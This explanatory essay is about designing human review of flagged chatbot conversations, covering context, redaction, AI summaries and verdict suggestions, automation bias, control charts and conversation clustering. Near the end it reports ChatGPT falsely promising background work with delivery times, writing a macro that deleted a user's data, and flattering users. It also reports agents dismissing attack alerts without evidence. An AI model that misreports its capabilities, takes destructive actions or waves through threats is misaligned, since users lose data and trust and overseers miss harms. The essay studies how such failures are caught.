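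Leaving information out can also waste reviewers' time, because they look for it elsewhere. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, surveyed 110 volunteer moderators on Reddit. More than 84% at least sometimes left the review queue to check the surrounding conversation, the user's history or past decisions. Reddit's current version has panels for surrounding discussion and user history, but 53 of the moderators at least sometimes used an older version without them, so the figure doesn't show that the panels fail. Some moderators need very little context. One described clearing a queue of up to 150 items in under ten minutes, or about four seconds each.

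A reviewer who looks at a conversation for four seconds can't spot a harm that builds up over weeks. *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model plays the victim of online scammers while people supervise. Apart from very short ones, the conversations averaged 44 messages over nearly eight days, and the longest had 487. Scammers usually brought up cryptocurrency or payment apps only after about 70 messages. A supervisor who read just the first 20 would see small talk about families, hobbies and the weather.

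The supervisors have two screens. On one, they decide whether to engage or ignore new contacts, using a table that shows the opening messages and the sender's name and picture. The other lists only the ongoing conversations that need attention. Supervisors can open the complete history of any of these, including messages sent before the conversation moved from a social network to WhatsApp. When the model is replying automatically, a person must check the conversation after every ten new messages from the scammer, or sooner if the scammer asks for a selfie or wants to switch apps.

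Chat operators could borrow both ideas. Reviewers could give most flags a quick look and open the full history for a few, and a worrying case that doesn't yet justify action could return to the queue after ten more messages. But Spokoyny and colleagues did not compare their screens with any alternative, and neither did the papers on GAZE and RankJudge. These papers show that people can work with such designs, but not whether the designs help them catch more problems.

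### Hidden names and imperfect redaction

More context also means that a stranger reads more of someone's private life, usually because of a false alarm.

The simplest protection is to hide the user's name and remove personal details from the text. In Project Lily, OpenAI's programme for rating ChatGPT's replies, contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information before they read the conversations. It acknowledged to Cox that sensitive details can still get through. According to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI warns that Privacy Filter, the model it uses to remove this information, can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has limited context.

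The contractors' screen also weakens the redaction by showing a summary of ChatGPT's memories of the user above the prompt. This summary sometimes reveals what the person has used ChatGPT for before and where they may live. Together, a town, a rare illness and a job can identify someone without a username. A reviewer rating the tone of a reply probably doesn't need to know the town.

Redaction protects people least in long conversations, which usually contain more identifying details. If a filter catches 98% of these details and each miss is independent, the chance that at least one gets through is about 10% in a conversation with five details and 64% in one with 50.

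Redaction can also remove information the reviewer needs. If the filter replaces every name with the same blank, the reviewer can't tell that the manager who ruined the man's life is the woman whose office hours he asked about. Using the same labels, such as "Person A" and "Workplace A", across all of a user's conversations would preserve that connection without revealing who she is.

Hiding names doesn't remove the duty to tell users that people may read their chats. In September 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that this kind of duty applies when an organisation collects the data, even if the eventual reader can't identify anyone. Before breaking the story, 404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users this. OpenAI did not answer, but Constantin reports that it pointed to a help page after publication.

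### Links, staged access and logs

Redacting text in the case view does little good if anyone can read the same text elsewhere. Bryan and Lurye (2025) report in *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’* that reporters asked the school district in Vancouver, Washington, for records about Gaggle, a program that scans pupils' writing. Officials sent links to the screenshots behind the alerts without realising that the links needed no password. Anyone with the links, including the reporters, could read almost 3,500 unredacted student documents. Pupils had written about suicide, addiction and eating disorders, and at least six about being gay or transgender or struggling with their gender.

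Gaggle now requires a login once an alert is 72 hours old. It leaves the links open until then because emergency contacts often receive alerts on their phones late at night and need to respond quickly. The change would probably have prevented this leak, because records requests are slow. But anyone who receives a forwarded link can still read the document during the first three days. It would be safer to include the pupil's name, the type of danger and its urgency in the alert, and require a code to open the document. The contact could then start phoning before opening it.

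Within the case view, an operator can open the log in stages:

1. The reviewer starts with the flagged message and two exchanges on either side, with names replaced by labels.
2. One click opens the full conversation.
3. Choosing a reason from a short list opens the user's other recent conversations.
4. The user's identity appears only when someone has to contact or report them.

Each stage takes a few seconds, but it protects users whose cases are resolved before the whole conversation is opened. When someone may be in immediate danger, waiting for permission could take too long, so the reviewer should be able to open everything at once, and a colleague can check the reason afterwards.

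The system should log every stage that a reviewer opens. GAZE similarly records each action, along with the time, the reviewer, the item's state before and after, and a reason code. These logs will deter misuse only if someone reads them. A supervisor could look for reviewers who open identities without recording a decision, or who return to a user's conversations after closing the case.

The operator can also use these logs to improve the default view. If reviewers open the full conversation in 80% of self-harm cases, two exchanges on either side are too few for that category. If they almost never open it for jailbreaks, the operator could show fewer exchanges there. OpenAI's April post mentions limited access, secure systems and confidentiality rules for its reviewers, but doesn't describe the stages or say who checks the logs.

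Internal access rules also can't keep stored chats out of a lawsuit. In *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025), OpenAI objected to the newspaper's demand for 20 million randomly sampled conversations and described removing personal details from them. An operator can limit what it might have to hand over by keeping only the decision and the messages the reviewer opened, and deleting them after a fixed period.

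### When hiding details makes danger harder to judge

Some systems show reviewers far less. When someone reports a direct message on the team chat program Zulip, moderators can see that message but not the rest of the thread, according to the help page *Report a message*. This works reasonably well for an insult at the office, since the person who reported it can explain what happened. When a detector flags a private chat, the reviewer has no such person to ask, and would probably misjudge both the reservoir message and the Tuesday message if shown only the flagged text.

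OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system for some business customers in which automated tools look for patterns across related interactions, and OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert. Images that may show child sexual abuse are an exception. The customer can investigate in its own records and choose whether to share anything. The design depends on a customer who can read the conversation. If someone uses a chatbot alone at home, hiding the text from the operator's staff means that nobody else reads it.

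The case for hiding details is strongest in schools, where the reviewer may know the pupil. Bryan and Lurye cite an advocate who said a self-harm alert in Durham, North Carolina, had revealed a student's sexuality or gender identity to an unsupportive family. After learning about Gaggle, a girl in Oklahoma stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, including questions about her period. Pupils who fear exposure may also stop writing messages that would show they are in danger. Hiding names also keeps a reviewer's opinion of a particular pupil from affecting the decision.

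One argument for showing reviewers more of a conversation is that a wrong decision can be more intrusive than reading a few extra messages. A student in Vancouver had to go to the principal's office because she had written a short story with a mildly violent scene. Gaggle's reviewers work from a screenshot, which may not include enough of a story for them to recognise it as fiction. Context also matters for pupils who really are in trouble. A counsellor who knows that a pupil's brother has just died will read a poem about death differently from a stranger, and that reading may well be the right one.

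How much the reviewer sees should depend on the purpose of the review. Someone who rates the chatbot's replies doesn't need the user's name, location or history, and hundreds of people may be doing this job, so the operator should hide as much as possible. Someone who judges whether a user is in danger needs the history, and the operator can protect privacy by keeping the number of readers small. OpenAI's long-term plan to let only serious risks reach a small, vetted team follows this approach. Even these reviewers rarely need the user's name to judge the danger, so the system can hide it until a colleague needs it to arrange a welfare check.

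## AI highlights, summaries and suggested verdicts

An operator can also show reviewers a language model's analysis of the conversation. The model can highlight passages, summarise the conversation or suggest a verdict. It can also close the case before a reviewer sees it. Each step leaves more of the judgement to the model than the last and makes the model's mistakes harder to notice.

### Highlighting passages

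A highlighting tool marks the words in a conversation that bear on the reviewer's decision. Some tools choose the words by estimating how much each one raised the detector's score. Others label passages by their role, for example marking one phrase as a threat and another as its target. The reviewer still has the full text and makes the whole decision.

Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, tested labelled passages and policy text on 25 working moderators at Snapchat. Each moderator judged 2,400 posts: 800 with no help, 800 with the text of the policy the post supposedly broke, and 800 with labelled passages. The labelled passages saved 1.34 seconds (7.4%) of the about 18 seconds moderators took per post, while the policy text saved no time. In a survey afterwards, 80% said they looked at the policy text only when in doubt, and 12% said they ignored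 it. Experienced chat reviewers may therefore not need it on screen until they ask for it.

Labels would save the example team less than five minutes a day if they cut 1.34 seconds from each of its 207 daily cases, but about an hour if they cut a four-minute review time by 7.4%.

Calabrese and colleagues also planted errors in the labels. A tenth of the posts broke no rule but were labelled as if they did, and another tenth broke a rule but had partly wrong labels. Moderators' accuracy did not change significantly, even on these posts. That is reassuring for short posts, which moderators can read in full, but a reviewer with a 300-message log will probably jump between highlights and miss any passage the tool didn't highlight. The study also took most of its labels from human annotators, because the best available model had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of only 53%.

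Highlights from a detector tend to repeat its mistakes. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that when a classifier wrongly called a comment toxic, the highlights sometimes marked a single swear word or political term that was harmless in context. On the reservoir message, such a tool might mark "finds her in the reservoir" and make the novelist look guiltier. Highlights can also be too sparse. *Extractive Adversarial Networks* (2018) argues that a minimal set of words only partly explains why a comment is objectionable, and proposes a second model that searches the unmarked text for anything the first missed.

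Neither method would help much with the question about when it gets dark on Tuesday, because it contains no alarming words. In the novelist's conversation, it would help to mark evidence against the flag too, such as the discussion of chapter nine.

### Summarising the conversation

The model summarizes the transcript, and perhaps the user's earlier conversations, in a paragraph for the reviewer. A 100-word summary takes 25 seconds to read, while a 300-message log takes nearly two hours. Without a summary, reviewers would usually have time to read only a small part of a long conversation.

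Nobody seems to have tested whether summaries help people review chat logs. The closest published figures are OpenAI's scores for its safety summaries, which are written for ChatGPT rather than for human reviewers. They averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factuality in more than 4,000 evaluations. These averages don't show how often a summary was badly wrong. An average of 4.34 could mean that a third of the summaries scored 5 and the rest 4, or that five in six scored 5 and the rest 1. A false summary may also do more harm in human review, where it could lead a reviewer to call the police, than in ChatGPT, where it could lead to an overcautious reply.

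Omissions are probably more dangerous than inventions, because a reviewer can check the log for a threat the user never made but has no reason to look for one the summary leaves out. For example, "The user asks about sunset, office hours and rehoming a dog" would accurately summarize most of what the man with the Tuesday message wrote, but it omits his remark that his former manager had ruined his life.

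The summary should therefore link each sentence to the messages behind it. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, built a similar feature into a system for security alerts, whose reports include links to the evidence. Checking five linked exchanges in a chat would take 75 seconds with the replies folded, slightly more than the 65 seconds that the case view leaves spare. A sentence such as "no earlier signs of risk" can't have a link, and the reviewer would have to read everything to confirm it. It would be better for the model to list which conversations it read. (Summaries can also spare reviewers graphic text, a use that belongs with the other ways of reducing exposure.)

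### Suggesting a verdict

To suggest a verdict, the model takes the conversation and the policy as input and shows the reviewer something like "Dismiss: fiction, 92% confident". The main danger is automation bias, or accepting a machine's suggestion without enough checking. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) distinguishes two forms: errors of omission, where people miss a problem because the system did not point it out, and errors of commission, where they act on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. People can also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, and ignore a useful tool after seeing it fail.

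Suggestions can change people's answers a great deal without saving any time. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 crowdworkers labelled the themes in excerpts from community discussions. When annotators couldn't see GPT-4's suggestions, a majority chose the same label in 40% of the cases where GPT-4 had suggested one. When they could see the suggestions, that share rose to between 81% and 87%, whether or not the screen disclosed that the suggestions came from an AI. Annotators who saw suggestions felt more confident but took 66 to 79 seconds per item, compared with 54 seconds for those who didn't, although an extra question about the suggestions may explain the added time.

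The experiment shows that suggestions distort measurement, but not whether they made people less accurate, because the themes were a matter of interpretation. Schroeder and colleagues measured GPT-4's average F1 as 0.47 against unaided human labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. An operator will likewise overestimate a model's precision if it calculates precision from decisions made with the model's verdict on screen. One theme also went from 4 excerpts to 19, which an operator tracking problems over time might mistake for a real increase in the problem.

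To find out whether suggestions mislead people, a study has to separate the cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) did this for 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. Showing people the model's two best answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right. When it was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. The suggestions therefore did no measurable harm, perhaps because people still had to choose between two answers. A chat review interface could similarly show the best argument for escalating a case next to the best argument for dismissing it.

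Showing evidence without a verdict may be safer still. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) gave people an AI assistant for checking facts in AI-written text. The assistant improved their accuracy, but they relied on it too much when it displayed its explanation, confidence and label. They trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. *The explanation makes sense* (2026) found increased reliance on AI explanations among people labelling news, and suggests that letting people verify claims independently might reduce it.

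Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, see a risk score from 1 to 20 when they decide whether to investigate a report of possible abuse or neglect. The tool marked the riskiest reports as mandatory investigations, which staff could decline only with a supervisor's approval. De-Arteaga and colleagues examined what staff did when a technical fault caused the tool to show some wrong scores. Staff investigated 66% of the reports marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those marked only because of a wrong score.

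They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Social workers who visited the families then offered services in more than half of the underestimated cases and in 15% of the rest.

The study was retrospective, and most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but the staff were making real decisions. Unlike Schroeder's crowdworkers, they had information from the call, could open the family's records and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Chat reviewers should probably also have access to the full log and some weeks of practice without suggestions.

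### Showing confidence

A confidence figure is of little use to a reviewer without the cutoff for escalation. If missing a harm is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the reviewer should escalate any case with more than a 2% chance of danger. A reviewer who doesn't know the cutoff may dismiss a case marked "8% chance of danger".

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) applies the formula behind this cutoff to security alerts. It assumes a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, which gives a cutoff of 1/11, or 9.1%. The table shows the results for one of the paper's two detectors.

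| Rule for escalating an alert | Missed attacks | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uncalibrated score of at least 50% | 27,400 | 12,034 |
| Uncalibrated score of at least 70% | 27,509 | 7,681 |
| Calibrated probability of at least 9.1% | 77 | 18,007 |

No analysts took part, so this is not strong evidence for better confidence displays. The second row assumes that people who see an uncalibrated score act only when it reaches 70%, and the third assumes that they always follow the recommendation. The simulation therefore mostly shows the effect of changing the threshold. Its extra safeguard, escalating alerts with a probability near 50%, changes nothing because these are already far above the 9.1% threshold. Chowdhury and Tanvir have planned a study with 40 people but have not yet run it.

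If an operator shows reviewers the AI's confidence, the clearest format is probably a frequency from past cases, such as "reviewers confirmed 3 in 100 flags like this; escalate above 2 in 100".

### Before or after the reviewer's own judgement

The simplest protection against automation bias is to hide the suggestion until the reviewer has judged the case. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) used a language model to find conversations in which an AI agent slipped out of its role, for example a customer's agent that started talking as if it worked for the hotel. To check the model, reviewers read 150 complete conversations without ever seeing its labels, and agreed with it on 91.1%. Their agreement is good evidence that the labels were right, because the reviewers could not have copied them.

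Other models would have made different suggestions. When Shekkizhar and colleagues gave the same sample of conversations to four models, the share each model flagged ranged from 28% to 46%.

Showing the suggested verdict first tells the reviewer what to look for, which could save time in an emergency. But a well-ordered queue already puts emergencies first, and a link to the worrying message would direct the reviewer's attention without suggesting a verdict.

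Showing the model's verdict after the reviewer has recorded a provisional answer can reveal something the reviewer missed. It also preserves a record of the reviewer's unaided judgment, which the operator can use to calculate precision. However, it takes more time. Suppose a provisional answer takes three seconds to record, the model's verdict differs from 15% of them, and each disagreement takes a minute to resolve. On 207 cases, that adds 41 minutes a day, more than half of the 72 minutes the team has to spare. If that is too much, the operator could limit suggestions to the most serious categories.

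### Closing cases automatically

With automatic closing, the model removes a case from the queue if it classifies the case as harmless. Reviewers see only the cases left open, so they cannot catch one that was wrongly closed.

Some models are not good enough to suggest verdicts. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), the model Haiku classified 1.25 million comments on news articles. It caught 65% of the comments that people had labelled toxic and wrongly flagged 19% of the rest.

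Letting a model search for evidence does not necessarily solve the problem. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model agents on 1,247 security alerts, 225 of which came from attacks. The agents could search the logs before dismissing an alert or passing it to an analyst. The paper compared five common agent designs, all using GPT-4.1, and each dismissed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. The simplest design, which made a few searches and decided in one pass, did best.

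The agents often treated an empty search as evidence of safety. One design dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found nothing, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found something. A chat agent could make the same mistake with the Tuesday message if it searched for earlier flags and found none.

Asking agents to check their own work made the results worse. One design corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong, and another corrected 25 but made 132 wrong. The agents also made about as many searches before dismissing an alert as before escalating one, although a wrong dismissal is harder to correct.

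Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, a second challenges it and a third rules on it. The system can dismiss an alert only if it has positive evidence that the activity was harmless or has searched thoroughly enough. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the standard designs.

The improvement may not carry over to chats. Two types of alert accounted for 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Escalating only those two types would have missed five attack alerts, while the new system missed seven, though nobody could have known that in advance. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer models may make fewer of these mistakes.

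Automatic closing can be useful even if it makes some mistakes. Suppose a model screened all 1,009 daily flags from the low threshold, nine of which are real problems, and closed enough harmless cases to bring the queue down to 225. If it wrongly closed 3.1% of the real problems, 8.7 a day would reach reviewers, more than the seven the team reads at the strict threshold. If it wrongly closed 40.4%, only 5.4 would. Reviewers would see more real problems than at the strict threshold as long as the model wrongly closed fewer than two in nine, or 22%.

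With the better system's error rates, only about 20 cases a day would remain open. The team could spend the rest of its time reading about 200 randomly chosen closed cases, and would find a wrongly closed one roughly every 17 days.

The operator can also restrict which cases a model may close. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) asked 240 crowdworkers to write keyword rules for when to trust a toxicity classifier. If a comment contained the keyword and the classifier labelled it toxic, the system would report it. On Wikipedia comments, the kind used to train the classifier, this gave higher precision than the classifier alone or keywords alone. On Reddit comments, precision was higher than with the classifier alone, but not than with keywords alone.

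On Reddit, people who saw a list of the classifier's most common cue words wrote less precise rules than people working without the classifier. This may be because the list led them to choose common words that often appear in harmless comments.

Lai and colleagues measured whether reported comments were toxic, but did not measure how many toxic comments the rules missed. An operator that closes cases automatically needs rules for when a "harmless" verdict is reliable. For example, it might let a model close cases in which the chatbot refused an exact copy of a known jailbreak, but never a case that mentions self-harm.

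*Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) describes a system that accepts a model's label only when its score is very high or very low, and sends the rest to people. Staff check samples of automatic and human labels at the same rate, and a label alone can't remove a video. The model's F1 ranged from 72.4% to 79.1% across the five largest language groups, so a chat operator should check closed cases separately for each language.

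### Measuring over-reliance

A high rate of agreement with the model doesn't prove over-reliance. Reviewers who accept 95% of suggestions may be careless, or the suggestions may be right 95% of the time. To tell which, the operator needs cases where it knows the suggestion is wrong, which it can seed into the review queue.

The example team's three reviewers can each read about 40 seeded cases a month, so the operator picks 40 conversations with real problems and gives each one to all three. One sees no suggestion, one sees the correct suggestion to escalate, and one sees a wrong suggestion to dismiss. The reviewers take turns in each role, so that differences in skill even out. The results might look like this:

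| Suggestion | Cases read | Problems missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40 | 6 (15%) |
| Correct | 40 | 2 (5%) |
| Wrong | 40 | 14 (35%) |

Over-reliance is the difference between the last row and the first, which is 20 percentage points here. With so few cases, the plausible range is about 2 to 38 points, so the team should combine several months of data before comparing reviewers or categories.

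In the table, correct suggestions prevent 10 misses per 100 problems and wrong ones cause 20, so suggestions reduce misses overall only if the model is wrong on fewer than a third of real problems. The standard agents in Tsegai's study dismissed at least 40% of attack alerts, so by this measure their suggestions would increase misses. The operator should repeat the test with harmless conversations and wrong suggestions to escalate them, because reviewers may resist one kind of wrong suggestion but not the other.

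If reviewers record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, the operator doesn't need a comparison group that works without suggestions. It can count how often wrong suggestions led reviewers to change a right answer to a wrong one, and how often correct suggestions led them to fix a wrong answer. The wrong suggestions should be mistakes the model has actually made, because reviewers would easily reject absurd ones and the test would underestimate how much they rely on the model.

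## Dashboards that show patterns across conversations

Reviewers who read one case at a time can easily miss a change that is spread over many cases. If real problems on the example service doubled from seven a day to 14, each of the three reviewers would confirm about five a day instead of two or three, and each might assume it was just a bad day. An overview dashboard makes such changes easier to notice by showing rates, trends and groups across many conversations.

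A small team should be able to use a dashboard to find out whether anything has changed, where it changed, and which conversations to open. For this, the dashboard needs charts of a few rates over time, the same rates broken down by category, language or chatbot version, and a link from every number to the cases behind it. The total number of messages screened since launch doesn't help with any of these tasks.

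### Why flag counts mislead

The number of flags a day is the easiest thing to chart, but it can change for reasons unrelated to how many people are in trouble. This table assumes that reviewers read every flag.

| What happened | Conversations | Flags | Confirmed problems | Confirmed per 100 flags | Confirmed per 100,000 conversations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary day | 100,000 | 207 | 7 | 3.4 | 7 |
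| Traffic doubles | 200,000 | 414 | 14 | 3.4 | 7 |
| Operator lowers the threshold | 100,000 | 1,009 | 9 | 0.9 | 9 |
| New detector halves the false alarms | 100,000 | 107 | 7 | 6.5 | 7 |
| Real problems double | 100,000 | 214 | 14 | 6.5 | 14 |

When traffic doubles, the team has twice the work, but the risk in each conversation stays the same. Lowering the detector's threshold produces almost five times as many flags, and the two extra confirmed problems are of a kind the detector was already missing the day before.

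In the last two rows, reviewers confirm the same share of flags, although in one case the detector has improved and in the other twice as many conversations contain a real problem. The rate per 100,000 conversations differs between the two cases, but it also rises when the operator lowers the threshold. The dashboard needs both rates, the counts behind them, and a vertical line on every chart marking each change of threshold, detector, chatbot or policy. Running the old and new detectors on the same week of conversations would show how much of a jump the new detector caused.

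If reviewers don't finish the queue, the dashboard should divide confirmed problems by the number of flags they read. On a day when one reviewer is ill, the team reads only 150 flags and confirms about five problems, and the lower count could look like an improvement.

### Control charts

Rates also move by chance. With an average of seven confirmed problems a day, the team will confirm ten or more on about one day in six, and four or fewer about as often. A control chart helps people decide which movements to investigate. It shows the rate over time, with a centre line at the long-run average and limits on either side. Mohammed, Worthington and Woodall (2008), in *Plotting basic control charts*, explain how to draw one for a proportion, known as a p-chart. The limits are

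$$p \pm 3\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where *p* is the average share of flags that reviewers confirm and *n* is the number they read that day. In the example, *p* is 7/207, or 3.4%, and the upper limit is just over 7.1%, which is 14.8 problems in 207 flags. The team can treat 14 in a day as chance but should investigate 15. The lower limit comes out below zero, so no single day can be good enough to count as a signal. The limits also have to move with *n*: the upper one is 8.8% on a day with 100 flags and 6.1% on a day with 400.

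For normally distributed data, a stable process crosses one of these limits about once in 370 points. Counts as small as seven have a skewed distribution, so the exact probability of 15 or more on an ordinary day is higher, at about 0.5%, or one false alarm every 200 days. That is tolerable for one chart. At that rate, a dashboard with 50 charts, covering ten categories in five languages, would produce a false alarm about every four days, and the team would soon develop alert fatigue. The team should watch a handful of charts and look at the breakdowns when one crosses its limit.

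The chart can take a few days to pick up a real change. If real problems doubled to 14 a day and false alarms stayed at 200, the rate would cross the limit on only about one day in three. A common extra rule is to investigate eight points in a row on the same side of the centre line, which catches smaller, lasting shifts. But Mohammed and colleagues warn that every added rule brings more false alarms from the chart. They also advise recalculating the limits when the definition of the data or the process changes, which for a chat operator includes every new detector.

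The formula assumes that cases are independent and that the underlying rate is constant. Twelve flags from one user in a night aren't independent, so the team should merge them into one case before counting. The rate also isn't constant when school holidays change it. If many points fall outside the limits, Mohammed and colleagues recommend finding out why, because a statistical correction alone won't explain it. Too little variation is also suspicious. They retell the statistician W. Edwards Deming's account of an inspector who was too frightened to record the real failure rates and made up acceptable ones. Reviewers might do the same if they think their manager expects a certain confirmation rate.

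### Charts for rarer harms

The three-sigma formula produces too many false alarms when events are rare. Suppose reviewers confirm a credible threat against another person about once every five days. The formula gives an upper limit of about 1.5 cases a day, so two cases would count as a signal. But two or more will occur by chance on about 1.7% of days, or about once every eight weeks. Exact limits, which a spreadsheet can calculate from the binomial distribution, would raise the threshold to three cases and produce a false alarm less than once in two years.

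A daily chart of a harm that appears once a month shows zero on most days. When rates are low, Benneyan (2008) suggests recording the number of cases between events, or the time between them. According to *The problem with dichotomizing quality improvement measures*, such a chart, called a g-chart when it counts cases, may reveal a change sooner because it gains a point at every event and doesn't start afresh each month.

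That advantage applies mainly to improvements. If threats arrive every 30 days on average, nearly one gap in ten will be three days or shorter by chance, so a single short gap is weak evidence of an increase. Two more threats within three days of the first would be much stronger evidence, because that would happen by chance only about 0.5% of the time. *Comparison of control charts for monitoring clinical performance using binary data* (Neuburger, Walker and colleagues, 2017) set four types of chart to give similar false alarm rates and found that the g-chart could not detect increases at all.

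The quickest chart for increases was the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which keeps a running score:

$$S_i = \max(0,\; S_{i-1} + w_i)$$

To detect a doubling in the odds that a flag is real, the example team would add 0.66 to the score for each confirmed problem and subtract 0.033 for each dismissed flag. It would investigate when the score passed a limit fixed in advance. In the paper's example, a hospital monitored deaths after bowel cancer surgery, with a baseline of 3%. The CUSUM signalled an increase in month 9, four months before the p-chart, which did so only through the rule about eight points in a row. A CUSUM score has no everyday meaning, however, so a team might display the p-chart and run a CUSUM in the background for the most serious categories.

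A confirmed plan for an attack doesn't need a chart, because the team should discuss each one on the day it comes in.

### Whether charts prevent harm

Control charts are the only part of such a dashboard with good evidence on outcomes, and that evidence comes from hospitals and is mixed. Duclos, Chollet and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of monitoring surgical outcomes using control charts*, randomly assigned 20 French surgical departments to receive charts every quarter and 20 to carry on as usual. Major adverse events, such as deaths and repeat operations, fell by 0.9 percentage points more in the group with charts (95% interval 0.4 to 1.4). The departments in that group also trained a pair of staff to lead the work, held seven review meetings on average and logged about 20 changes to care each, so the charts may explain only part of the difference.

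*Early recognition and response to increases in surgical site infections* (Baker, Ilieş and colleagues, 2022) tested adding weekly charts to the usual infection monitoring in 29 American hospitals. The charts led to 74 formal investigations, compared with 24 from the usual methods, and investigators found many more infections that followed lapses in good practice. Infections did not fall, with 0.87 per 100 operations with the charts and 0.79 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

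Noticing a change does not seem to be enough. A chat operator should decide in advance who investigates a signal and who then has the authority to change the detector, the chatbot or the staffing. A later trial of chart training in English hospitals doesn't settle whether noticing is enough, because chart use rose in both groups. *Cluster randomised evaluation of a training intervention* (Schmidtke, Kudrna and colleagues, 2024) calls for more research linking charts to outcomes.

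### Grouping conversations by topic

Once a rate has risen, the team needs to know what the new cases have in common. It can read 15 confirmed cases to find out, but not a week's 1,449 flags, let alone 100,000 conversations a day. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the system that Anthropic built so that its staff could see topics before, and usually instead of, transcripts. It works in these steps:

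1. A language model summarises what the user asked for in each conversation and leaves out private details.
2. Another model turns each summary into an embedding.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into a chosen number of groups. It assigns each one to the nearest of several centre points, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats this until the groups settle.
4. A language model reads a sample of summaries from each group and writes a title and description.
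5. The system drops groups with too few users or conversations, and a model removes any group whose description still contains private information.
6. A language model arranges the groups under broader headings, which analysts browse as a tree or a map. They can colour the map by growth or by the share of conversations flagged.

Tamkin and colleagues estimated that grouping 100,000 conversations, a full day's traffic on the example service, would cost $48.81. At that price, grouping a week's flagged conversations would cost less than a dollar, though long chats cost more.

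People checked 200 of Clio's summaries and judged 96% of them accurate. In long conversations on several topics, the model sometimes left out some of the requests, but it usually kept the more harmful ones. About 3% of the conversations in a typical group did not clearly belong there. The researchers also generated 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 broad topics in 15 languages, and Clio placed 94% under the right topic. On a second set about worrying subjects such as drug manufacture, it placed 84% correctly, perhaps partly because the model that wrote those conversations was evasive. Each topic had about a thousand conversations and the researchers supplied the broad headings, so the test is good evidence that Clio counts common topics correctly, but not that it would discover a topic with only five conversations.

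Clio helped Anthropic find misuse that was invisible in single conversations. One large group of conversations contained requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same subject. None of the conversations broke the rules, but staff investigated the accounts, found that they were coordinated and removed them.

Grouping also exposed weaknesses in Anthropic's detectors. For each group, Tamkin and colleagues compared the share of conversations the detectors flagged with a model's rating of how worrying the conversations were. The two mostly rose together (a correlation of 0.71), but the detectors often flagged CVs and the combat statistics of *Dungeons & Dragons* monsters, and frequently missed translations of sexually explicit text. The comparison treated the model's ratings as correct, which is a weakness, although they had agreed well with human ratings in an earlier check.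 A small team could compare its flags with its reviewers' decisions instead. If 90 of last week's flags concerned monster combat and reviewers confirmed none of them, the detector needs an exception.

All this shows what staff found with Clio, but not how much they would have found without it.

### Grouping the chatbot's mistakes

Clio mainly groups conversations by what users ask for. If a chatbot deleted someone's data while helping with a spreadsheet, the conversation would appear among ordinary requests for spreadsheet help. To find faults in the chatbot, the team has to group conversations by what went wrong.

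*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI looks for patterns across ChatGPT conversations. Language models search past conversations, from users whose settings allow it, for signs that the user's mood got worse. They then judge whether ChatGPT did something to cause it, quote the evidence, and group similar faults. ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave, in conversations where the user's mood worsened.

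In one conversation, ChatGPT wrote an Excel macro that deleted whole rows when the user may have meant to delete only certain cells, and the user lost all their data. In another, it promised to work in the background, which it couldn't do, and gave delivery times, so the user waited for hours. Neither conversation contained anything that a detector for dangerous content is designed to flag.

OpenAI compared the judges' severity scores with labels from human experts. GPT-5's scores were closer to the experts' than those of the older models o3 and o1, and GPT-5 was also better at finding real faults without raising false alarms. The test set contained a higher share of bad behaviour than real traffic does, so precision in daily use will be lower. The judges' groups also matched known differences between ChatGPT models, such as GPT-5's cooler tone, which is reassuring but is weaker evidence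 that the judges find faults nobody knew about.

A search for conversations in which the user's mood worsens will miss faults that users enjoy, such as ChatGPT's flattery in early 2025. An operator should run the same analysis on randomly chosen conversations in which the user seemed happy.

### Keeping the groups comparable

If the software regroups conversations every week, "relationship advice" may cover different kinds of conversation each time, so a rise in its numbers may not mean that more people are asking for such advice. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a tool for analysing AI agent logs that deals with this by giving the data and the set of groups separate version numbers. New material goes into the existing groups until someone publishes a new set.

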